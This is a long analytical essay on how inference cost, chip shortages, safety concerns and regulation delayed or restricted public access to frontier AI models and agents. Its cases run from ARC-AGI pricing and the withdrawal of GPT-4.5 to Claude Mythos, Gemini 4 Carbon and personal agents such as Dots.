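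Customers could not buy the capability that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 until a year later, when a model with a similar score went on sale. The deployment lag looks like four months because OpenAI released a model under the same name in April 2025.

Cost probably explains why OpenAI did not sell the 1,024-attempt setting, since few customers would pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for one answer. OpenAI did sell the same method on a smaller scale. In June 2025 it released o3-pro to subscribers on its Pro and Team plans and to developers. o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recommended it for questions where reliability matters more than speed. We would expect this if the method was useful but too expensive for OpenAI to offer to everyone.

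### A similar score for $11.64

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and its Pro version solved 90.5% of the puzzles in the original ARC-AGI benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. According to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison, each puzzle cost $11.64, and efficiency had improved about 390-fold in one year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also reports the 390-fold improvement.

The ratio is $4,560 divided by $11.64, so it depends on the o3-pro price, which ARC Prize had adopted only the day before. The gain would be about 290 times with the December 2024 estimate, about 2,900 times with the March 2025 estimate, and about 40 times with the reduced price of the ordinary o3.

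The saving came from using fewer tokens, even though each token cost more. GPT-5.2 Pro's output price was $168 per million tokens, so $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, compared with 57 million in the o3 run, a reduction of about 820-fold. This may overstate the reduction. The Pro version cost 12 times as much per token as the ordinary GPT-5.2, perhaps because it does more computation per billed token. At the ordinary price, $11.64 would buy about 830,000 tokens, and the reduction would be about 70-fold.

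The 390-fold improvement depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI had pushed the preview far into diminishing returns to reach 87.5%, so there was a great deal of waste to remove. Compared with the preview's cheaper setting, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 percentage points higher at a little under half the cost. That is a large improvement for one year, but far smaller than 390-fold.

Some of the gain may also be specific to these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They concluded that the model had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training, and that models could now overfit to the benchmark even though its test puzzles were secret. They could not measure how much this helped. The o3 preview had also trained on ARC puzzles, so Gemini was not the only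 model in the comparison with this possible advantage.

Even at $11.64, a puzzle cost more than twice what ARC Prize had paid a person. Harder puzzles cost even more. On ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version, the company Poetiq wrote a program that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. The program raised the score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, or 38 times as much. ARC Prize has since moved on to a third version with interactive environments. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a rule that would exclude the o3 run that scored 87.5%.

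### Cheaper reasoning for developers

Few customers needed 1,024 attempts, and the price of ordinary reasoning fell much sooner. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, and its performance approached that of the top models, according to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*. The output price was about a 27th of o1's. DeepSeek later disclosed that its daily serving cost was less than a sixth of its theoretical revenue, which suggests that even this price left a wide margin. Long reasoning was therefore cheap enough to offer widely in early 2025, although the very best reasoning was still too expensive.

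OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% on 10 June 2025, eight weeks after its release, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the company's notice to developers, credited improvements to the software that serves the model and described it as the "same exact model". Better serving software can produce large savings, as Microsoft's experience with BERT showed. But Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the price. Competition gave OpenAI a strong reason to cut the price even if its own costs had not fallen fivefold, and it published no cost figures that would show whether competition or lower costs explained the cut.

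The reason for a later price cut is similarly ambiguous. In July 2026, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, by about 80% three weeks after its release. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the price of Sol, the most powerful model, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both OpenAI's efficiency improvements and pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

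### The GPT-5 router

Free ChatGPT users do not see token prices, and most do not know that it offers several models. Before August 2025 they had to choose a reasoning model themselves, and fewer than 1% did. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that selected a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the content of each question. Sam Altman said soon afterwards that the share of users who used reasoning had risen to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

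Routing usually saves money, but it raised the cost of serving free users because nearly all of them had already been using the fast model. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, and the share of users who used reasoning equals the share of requests that did, the average cost per request would have risen by about 50% for free users and about 90% for Plus subscribers. The true increases could be quite different, since OpenAI has published neither the cost ratio nor the share of requests.

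Some users suspected the opposite, that the router was sending expensive questions to cheaper models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI sharply reduced paying customers' allowance for reasoning and then, after complaints, raised it to 3,000 messages a week. The router gave reasoning to many people who had never asked for it, while the lower allowance took some away from those who used it most.

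OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, on 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2. They would now get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. People have given three reasons for the change:

- *Choice.* OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* stated that the change would "maximize choice", and the company told the magazine WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.
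- *Waiting time.* A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.
- *Cost.* The Decoder added that reasoning was expensive for a company already losing money, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated this as the main reason.

Waiting time is the best-supported explanation, because the evidence for it comes from inside the company and OpenAI's later changes are consistent with it. In January and February 2026 OpenAI twice shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the first time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, even though they had deliberately chosen a slow model. But shorter thinking also costs less, so OpenAI had a financial reason to act on this preference.

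Cost better explains why the router stayed for Plus and Pro subscribers. They waited just as long, but their fees help pay for the computation. However, subscribers may be more patient, which would explain the difference even if cost played no part.

The figures from August suggest that the default determines whether most people use reasoning, so moving it to a menu is a significant change. Free users could choose a reasoning model before the router existed, but hardly any did, even after R1 was released at a low price. Habit and ignorance of the options therefore limited the spread of reasoning, as did cost and latency, and cheaper chips would not remove the habit or the ignorance.

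### What each plan includes

OpenAI continued to offer free users some reasoning but kept its strongest models for people who pay:

| Date | Free and Go plans | Higher plans |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 with automatic reasoning | GPT-5, with a manual choice of reasoning |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant by default, Thinking from a menu | Router kept for Plus and Pro |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini, through the Thinking menu | GPT-5.4 Thinking, with the mini model after the limit |
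| July 2026 | No access to GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra for the Pro reasoning option |

The October release also reduced waiting. GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools and then add further findings, which shortens the time to the first visible token without reducing the computation. OpenAI still gave free users Luna, its line of smaller and cheaper models, which suggests that latency was not the only obstacle to giving everyone the same model. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna's output price after the July cut was a tenth of Terra's.

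In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan with access to a faster version of GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers to its other Pro plans cannot get the faster version, even by buying extra credits.

### Ord on who gets a capability, and when

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had predicted this kind of division. In 2025 he examined what would happen if AI companies improved their systems mainly by using more computation for each answer. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of this computation recurs with every request, and Ord expects it to affect access in several ways.

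A new model that needs more computation to run would reach fewer people at first. A company can use the chips that trained a model to run many copies of it, perhaps millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might also cost more than the people do. Ord sees an advantage in this because policymakers and safety researchers could study such systems before they had large effects on society. The o3 preview fits this description well. It cost hundreds of times more than a person, and the public learned what it could do in December 2024, a year before a comparable product was released.

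Access would also depend more on money. Ord told 80,000 Hours that rich and poor people could use the same AI until OpenAI introduced a plan at ten times the price. But somebody who needs only a few very good answers could afford them, and Ord worries that such a person might seek information about chemical or biological weapons. Using more computation per answer also weakens rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, could perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> if it used 10,000 times more computation per answer.

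Ord's argument depends on companies using the extra computation to serve customers, but he also discusses using it for training. A company can have a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind did this with its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The final network was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a professional player, when it did not. If the method worked as well for language models, much of the cost would move from each answer back into training.

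Epoch AI responds that the cost per answer is real but temporary. It compared two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at its low setting, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

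The threefold fall in cost on FrontierMath and the 390-fold fall on ARC-AGI cover nearly the same period. They probably differ mostly because of where each comparison starts. OpenAI sold o4-mini as a small, economical model but ran the o3 preview with almost no regard for expense. A typical product is closer to o4-mini, so the ARC-AGI figure is a poor guide to how fast ordinary reasoning gets cheaper.

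Epoch AI also gives reasons the decline in cost might slow. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, however well developers train them, and models distilled from larger ones tend to be brittle. Such models do especially well on benchmarks, so benchmark comparisons could overstate the decline. Epoch AI accepts Ord's point that the hardest new tasks need long outputs, which someone has to pay for each time.

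The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Epoch AI describes the price of a fixed ability and Ord mainly describes the price of the best ability available at a given moment. The best ability can stay expensive while any fixed ability gets cheaper. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* supports this reading. It finds that the largest number of tokens a model can usefully use has grown over time, so a more expensive setting is always available. It also finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any inference budget, which limits how far a small model can catch up by thinking longer. Using a tenth of the training computation for the same performance takes about 25 times more computation per answer, close to the rate in Ord's example.

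Ord has so far been right about which ChatGPT users get the best model, since free users had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 or to GPT-6 Sol in October. Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate how long free users wait for an equivalent. If the cost of an ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, an answer that costs $4,560 would take three to four years to fall to the $5 that ARC Prize paid a person.

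## Frontier models released narrowly or withdrawn: GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos

Anyone could subscribe to use OpenAI's strongest reasoning, but companies have restricted some large models further, by refusing to sell them to most customers at any price or by withdrawing them from sale. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its developer API in 2025, citing its need for computing power. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, citing the danger of misuse, although a leaked draft of its announcement also mentioned the cost of running the model.

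### GPT-4.5 and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model, on 27 February 2025. The company improved the model by using more data and computation in training instead of teaching it to reason at length. The model's cost therefore came from the computation needed for each token, not from long answers. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the launch announcement, describes the model as "very large and compute-intensive" and not a replacement for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of short factual questions in a test correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

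Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 is live in the API!*. At that price, a 500-token answer cost 7.5 cents before counting the input.

In ChatGPT, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use GPT-4.5 at first. Sam Altman said OpenAI was out of GPUs and would widen access after adding tens of thousands the following week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a ‘Different Kind of Intelligence’*. OpenAI planned to include the cheaper Plus plan that week.

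The GPT-4.5 release is the clearest example so far of the chip limit, because OpenAI tied wider access to a delivery of hardware and announced no change to the model or its safeguards. Outsiders cannot check Altman's account, but it is consistent with how OpenAI treated subscribers and developers. ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, so heavy use adds to OpenAI's costs but not its income, and OpenAI limited them by plan. Developers pay for every token, and OpenAI let all paying developers use the model from the first day because the price discouraged heavy use.

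### The withdrawal from developers

OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API for developers, because it was balancing current products against "building future models". On 14 April, less than seven weeks later, it released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, was that the new model was similar or better on many key capabilities and was much cheaper and faster. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, about a 38th and a 19th of GPT-4.5's prices.

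OpenAI's own test results support only part of this:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| Hard instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 54.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.1 was much better at coding and mathematics, but GPT-4.5, the larger model, still led on science and on following hard instructions. None of these tests covers writing or coaching, which OpenAI had recommended GPT-4.5 for.

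Developers disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 was worth its price. On OpenAI's forum, one called it underpriced and expected to spend more than $100,000 a month on it. Another replied that it cost ten times as much as any alternative, and that a cheaper model with careful instructions could almost match its results. In a later thread there about the model's removal (2025), one developer wrote that GPT-4.1 was still far behind GPT-4.5 in their tests, while another had hesitated to keep using GPT-4.5 because of the cost.

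OpenAI's public statements suggest that it withdrew GPT-4.5 to free up computing capacity. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company was phasing out the model to prioritise future models, as Techzine reported. A forum user in the same thread summarised Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, as saying more explicitly that OpenAI needed "those GPUs back". The summary is consistent with the official statement, but it isn't a transcript and adds little evidence.

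If OpenAI was short of chips, it could have raised the price until only the developers most willing to pay remained. One reason not to is that a very large model needs enough chips to hold all its parameters, however few people use it. With fewer requests sharing those chips, each request would have cost more to serve.

However, Techzine also reported that GPT-4.5 would stay in ChatGPT for paying customers. OpenAI therefore still had to keep the model in memory, and developers' requests could have helped fill its batches. Closing the API would have freed many chips only if developers were using many. If they were not, OpenAI may have wanted mainly to avoid maintaining an extra product that most developers could replace. It published no usage figures that would show whether developers were using many chips.

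Quality also contributed to the withdrawal. OpenAI's technical paper at first stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but the company deleted the line within hours (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's small reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87.3% on the mathematics test in the table. Many developers would have kept paying $150 per million tokens if no other model had performed nearly as well, so the price became a reason for withdrawal partly because OpenAI had a cheaper substitute.

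### Claude Mythos and the leaked draft

The public learned about Anthropic's next-generation model, Claude Mythos, by accident. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The files included a draft announcement of Mythos, a model larger and more capable than Opus, then Anthropic's top line.

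In the draft, Anthropic gave two reasons for caution, cybersecurity and cost. It wrote that the model was far ahead of any other at cyber tasks and that similar models would soon help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to release the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the draft, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

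The draft gives the model's danger as the reason for choosing who would get it first, and its cost as a reason for everyone else to wait. A reader who saw only one of the two passages would conclude either that safety alone held the model back, from the passage on cyber risk, or that safety was an excuse, from the passage on cost.

Anthropic confirmed that the documents were genuine but described them as "early drafts of content considered for publication". The cost statement is still fairly good evidence, because the company had nothing to gain by inventing it and the draft was close enough to publication to have a page layout and a date. But the statement describes only the situation when it was written, and the draft doesn't show whether Anthropic would have released an efficient Mythos without new safeguards.

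In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' June article *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. This caution had a basis in tests, in which Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, Axios reported.

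Glasswing partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. One outside commentator thought Anthropic had set the price to discourage partners from wasting scarce capacity, and that demand so far exceeded the hardware that no market price existed. Another thought the price was about right and would fall by late 2026, as more machines that link many chips together came into service. If Mythos is a mixture of experts, a machine with enough linked memory could serve it for little more than it costs to serve a smaller model. Both commentators assumed a shortage of suitable hardware, but neither had access to Anthropic's costs.

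A shortage of computing capacity was plausibly the real reason Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to a few partners. Anthropic could not have given everyone a model that used several times as many chips per token. Limiting access saved chips whatever the motive, and a company gains more respect by citing public safety than by admitting that it cannot meet demand.

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence against the view that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because it was expensive to serve. OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 to every paying developer at $150 per million output tokens, more than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. A company can charge customers for a high serving cost, so that cost alone doesn't explain turning them away. Anthropic also chose its partners for their work in defending software, though it would have earned more from its scarce chips by selling to the highest bidders. Its chips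 were scarce partly because it chose to use most of its computing for research.

### Fable 5 and the export-control order

Anthropic brought a model of this class to the public on 9 June 2026. It released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with added safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. Prices and access then changed as follows:

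| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Any customer | $10 and $50 |
| 12 June to 1 July | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Nobody | None |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 and $40 |

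Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, smaller models that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one, such as a request about hacking or biological weapons, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, usually answers instead. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Classifiers add to the serving cost because they also run on harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that an early version of the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

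Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model then because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". She told Axios that the guardrails were deliberately strict at launch and would block some legitimate work.

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to take both models offline. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models, ranked Fable 5 first on its index of AI ability but noted that nobody could use it. The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic wrote on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it had restored access to Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" after the government approved it.

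The law's effect is the easiest to identify because a single official order made the models unavailable on a known date. Neither the cost of running them nor their safeguards could have changed much in three days, so without the order Fable 5 would have stayed on sale.

### What the order of events can establish

The sequence from April to June is much harder to interpret. The leaked draft made efficiency a condition of general release, and the April announcement made safeguards a condition. By 9 June the price had fallen 60% and the safeguards were ready. The release date shows only when the later condition was met, and outsiders cannot tell which that was. Penn's statement points to the safeguards, but she was speaking for a company that had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier and had good reason both to add revenue and to appear careful.

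The price cut is also uncertain evidence of lower costs, because Anthropic may have accepted a smaller margin. If costs did fall, part of the saving may have come from better serving software and part from changes to the model. Mythos 5 was an updated model, and Anthropic has not disclosed its size. The wide release could also have lowered the cost per request by bringing in enough requests to fill larger batches. If Anthropic expected this, the decision to release the model widely partly caused the lower price.

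But running cost cannot explain why any customer could buy Fable 5 while only vetted organisations could buy Mythos 5, since the two are the same model and cost customers the same. Nor can it explain why Mythos 5.2 was still restricted in November, when it cost about a third as much as Mythos Preview and less than Fable 5 had cost on general sale. Anthropic's stated concern, that people could misuse the model for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, explains both restrictions.

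This supports the safety explanation for the version without full safeguards, but it doesn't prove that safety was the only reason in April. Anthropic could perhaps have released some form of Mythos Preview earlier with weaker safeguards, and it might have done so if the model had been cheap to run. Axios described Anthropic as moving in less than three months from a model for which no safeguards were sufficient to a public version. Either Anthropic made rapid progress on safeguards or it had overstated the difficulty in April. The number of partners also grew before June, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It therefore had enough chips for some expansion, though serving 150 organisations takes far less capacity than serving the public.

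Safety and cost probably both limited the release in April, when Anthropic had neither finished its safeguards nor made the model efficient, and safety alone has probably restricted the Mythos versions since June. Showing that cost delayed the general release would require evidence that the safeguards were ready before the model was cheap enough, such as dated test results or Anthropic's serving costs, neither of which is public.

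### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a useful contrast because its price gives no sign that it cost more to run than the model before it. On 28 October 2026 Google released Carbon only to a small group of cyber defenders, two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached paying users, as Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compares the two models on the same set of tasks:

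| | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price per million tokens, input and output | $4 and $20 | $4 and $20 |
| Cost per task at standard prices | $7.68 | $7.76 |
| Score on the firm's index | 50 | 59 |

Danger explains Google's limited release of Carbon better than running cost does, because on cost alone Google should have sold Carbon as widely as Argon. Google reported that Carbon led three outside cybersecurity tests, including one where it scored 88.2% at finding real software flaws. Google also chose the first users for their work in security.

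A chip shortage remains possible, since Google was already short of computing power for Argon. But if Carbon uses about as many chips per task as Argon, customers who switch between them take up no extra capacity. Additional use would, and Google was encouraging it by selling Carbon at half price. The discount is weak evidence that chips were plentiful, because Google had offered the same one on Argon. The equal prices are also only a rough guide to cost, since Google could have charged the same for a model that was more expensive to run.

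Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced on 10 November that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Moon (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, also described the earlier release as limited to cybersecurity companies. Thirteen days is long enough to give defenders a short head start and test safeguards with real users, but probably too short for Google to make the model much more efficient.

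Google may also routinely release its best models in stages. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon, too, went first to selected users, on 30 September, about two weeks before paying customers got it. Competition may have influenced when Google ended Carbon's restricted release, since it opened the model the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Safety best explains the choice of Carbon's first users, but any of these causes could explain the length of the wait.

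## Personal agents and video generation limited after launch

In the second half of 2026, SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI each released a personal agent, a program that does tasks such as answering email, booking tickets or shopping. None waited until its agent was cheap to run. SpaceX and OpenAI then limited how much subscribers could use their agents or who could have one, while Meta accepted the expense.

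### Why an agent costs more than a chat

A chatbot can often answer a question with a single call to the model. An agent asked to book a restaurant has to open the website, read the page, choose a time, fill in the form and check that the booking went through. Each step usually takes at least one call, and the agent normally sends the model the record of the task so far every time. If each step adds c tokens to the record, a task with n steps requires the model to read

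total input tokens = c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier ones, ten steps take 110,000 input tokens and 40 steps take 1.64 million, about 15 times as many. Caching the tokens the model has already processed makes most of this input cheaper, but not free.

An agent also needs a machine to work on. OpenAI gives each of its agents, called Dots, its own cloud computer, which uses memory and processor time in addition to the chips that run the model.

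Finally, an agent works even when nobody is talking to it, so it keeps adding inference costs when a chatbot would cost almost nothing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching for suitable apartments and noticing a drop in the price of a television the user recently bought. An agent that checks something every half hour makes 1,440 checks a month, and most of them will probably find nothing.

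### An estimate of the monthly cost

Developers who use OpenAI's models pay published prices for each token, so the model's share of an agent's cost can be estimated. The following assumptions are illustrative, since the companies' actual averages are not public:

- The agent does five tasks a day with 20 calls each, and makes 50 background checks of one call each. That is 150 calls a day, or 4,500 a month.
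- Each call has 20,000 input tokens, 18,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, at $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached ones and $50 per million output tokens. The monthly cost with Astra is therefore

4,500 × (2,000 × $10 + 18,000 × $1 + 500 × $50) ÷ 1,000,000 = 4,500 × $0.063 ≈ $284.

The same calculation for smaller models gives much lower figures:

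| Model | Price per million tokens: new input, cached input, output | Cost per call | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $1, $50 | 6.3 cents | $284 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2, $0.20, $12 | 1.4 cents | $61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $0.10, $10 | 1.1 cents | $49 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.01, $0.50 | 0.06 cents | $3 |

The Terra prices are converted from the credit rates OpenAI charges for its office add-ins, assuming a credit is worth the same for Terra as for Astra.

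At these prices, an agent that used only Astra would cost nearly three times the $100 monthly fee of the cheapest ChatGPT Pro plan and 14 times the $20 fee of the Plus plan. The cost is proportional to the number of calls, so a tenth as much work would cost $28. Without caching, the original workload would cost about $1,000.

If OpenAI's serving cost were about a sixth of its prices, as DeepSeek's was in 2025, the Astra agent would cost about $47 a month to run, which is more than the price of a $20 plan but less than that of a $100 plan. The estimate leaves out the cloud computer, which would raise the cost, and it assumes a fairly busy user, while many subscribers use less than they pay for.

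OpenAI already set similar limits on its models in Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming. In five hours, Plus subscribers could send roughly 5 to 45 messages to Astra, 15 to 160 to GPT-6.1 Sol and 350 to 3,000 to Luna, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*.

### Grok Bot

SpaceX launched Grok Bot in August 2026. By October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September. Over the last weekend of October, some subscribers saw their usage jump from 50% to 100% of their weekly allowance, Сизов (2026) reported in *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot через «неприйнятно високі» витрати*. When a user who had run out four days early asked for a reset, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Grok Bot is growing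 fast*.

Musk's reply is unusually direct evidence that cost limited use. He had little to gain from telling paying customers that the product lost money, and the timing has no other obvious explanation. He had also told analysts in October that customers, who pay a flat fee, were using Grok more each week.

But SpaceX had chips it could have used. It was renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk said he aimed to split computing power equally between SpaceX's own AI products and outside customers. He said contracts were being renewed at higher prices and that a new data centre might pay for itself within six months in 2027. Grok Bot therefore competed with outside customers for chips, as Google's search answers did. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, so the company could probably have covered Grok Bot's losses for longer,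 but it chose to limit use.

### Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots, which ran entirely on GPT-6 Astra, on 29 September 2026. It limited access to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans and offered large companies a trial version. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait for access. OpenAI said that use did not count towards a subscriber's allowance for the first month.

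On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots were "on the compute heavy side". *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency, which Fry expected to happen. The next day OpenAI announced that Dots would send some tasks to smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said did better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. By 20 November it was testing Dots on the Plus plan (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*), and on 2 December it opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe.

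Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI credited the expansion to better token efficiency and said GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. That ratio would cut the monthly cost estimated above from $284 to about $41 at developer prices, and to less at OpenAI's own cost.

This sequence supports the thesis better than most because OpenAI named the obstacle before removing it, whereas in the earlier cases the explanation usually came after the launch. OpenAI also sold the agent at a high price while it was expensive to run, as we would expect if cost was the obstacle.

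There are other explanations, though. OpenAI often gives new features to its most expensive plans first, as it did with Codex in 2025, and it said it had spent the two months making Dots more reliable with the help of Pro users. It also had a motive to stress efficiency, since investors were worried about its computing bills. And it does not seem to have been desperately short of chips. In late October it doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 Pro plans, cancelled a planned cut for the $200 plan and kept the extended limits for Dots, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. However, higher limits for a small group of Pro subscribers cost much less than admitting everyone on Plus, so OpenAI could afford them sooner.

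The delay in Europe was more likely due to regulation than cost, since Pro subscribers there would have used about as much computing power as Americans on the same plan.

### Whether routing changes the product

The Dots that Plus subscribers received in December differed from those Pro subscribers had used in September, because Astra no longer did every task. Unlike the GPT-5 router, the router for Dots was meant to lower costs.

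The loss on ordinary errands is probably small. OpenAI tests its models with LifeVal, a set of 169 everyday tasks such as finding a nursery, ordering groceries and filling in benefit forms. The larger GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, and the older GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% at about half the estimated cost, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. OpenAI has not released the full task list or the grading method, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. GPT-6.1 Terra may do better or worse than GPT-5.6.

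An average can hide a loss on the hardest tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* states that the most demanding projects still need Astra. Suppose the router sends 80% of tasks to a smaller model, a tenth of those really need the larger one, and the smaller model fails on them 30 percentage points more often. The extra failures are then

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.4% of all tasks,

or between three and four a month for a user with five tasks a day. These numbers are invented, but a few extra failures may matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, since an agent can send the wrong email or buy the wrong ticket.

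GPT-6.2 Sol could remove this concern if it matches GPT-6 Astra on hard tasks, but OpenAI's figure of a seventh compares only their costs. Running the same tasks with and without the router would show whether quality differs. Until then, the December launch is evidence that Dots became widely available, but not that the September version did. The deployment lag was about two months for a product named Dots, but may have been longer for one as capable as the September version.

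### Muse

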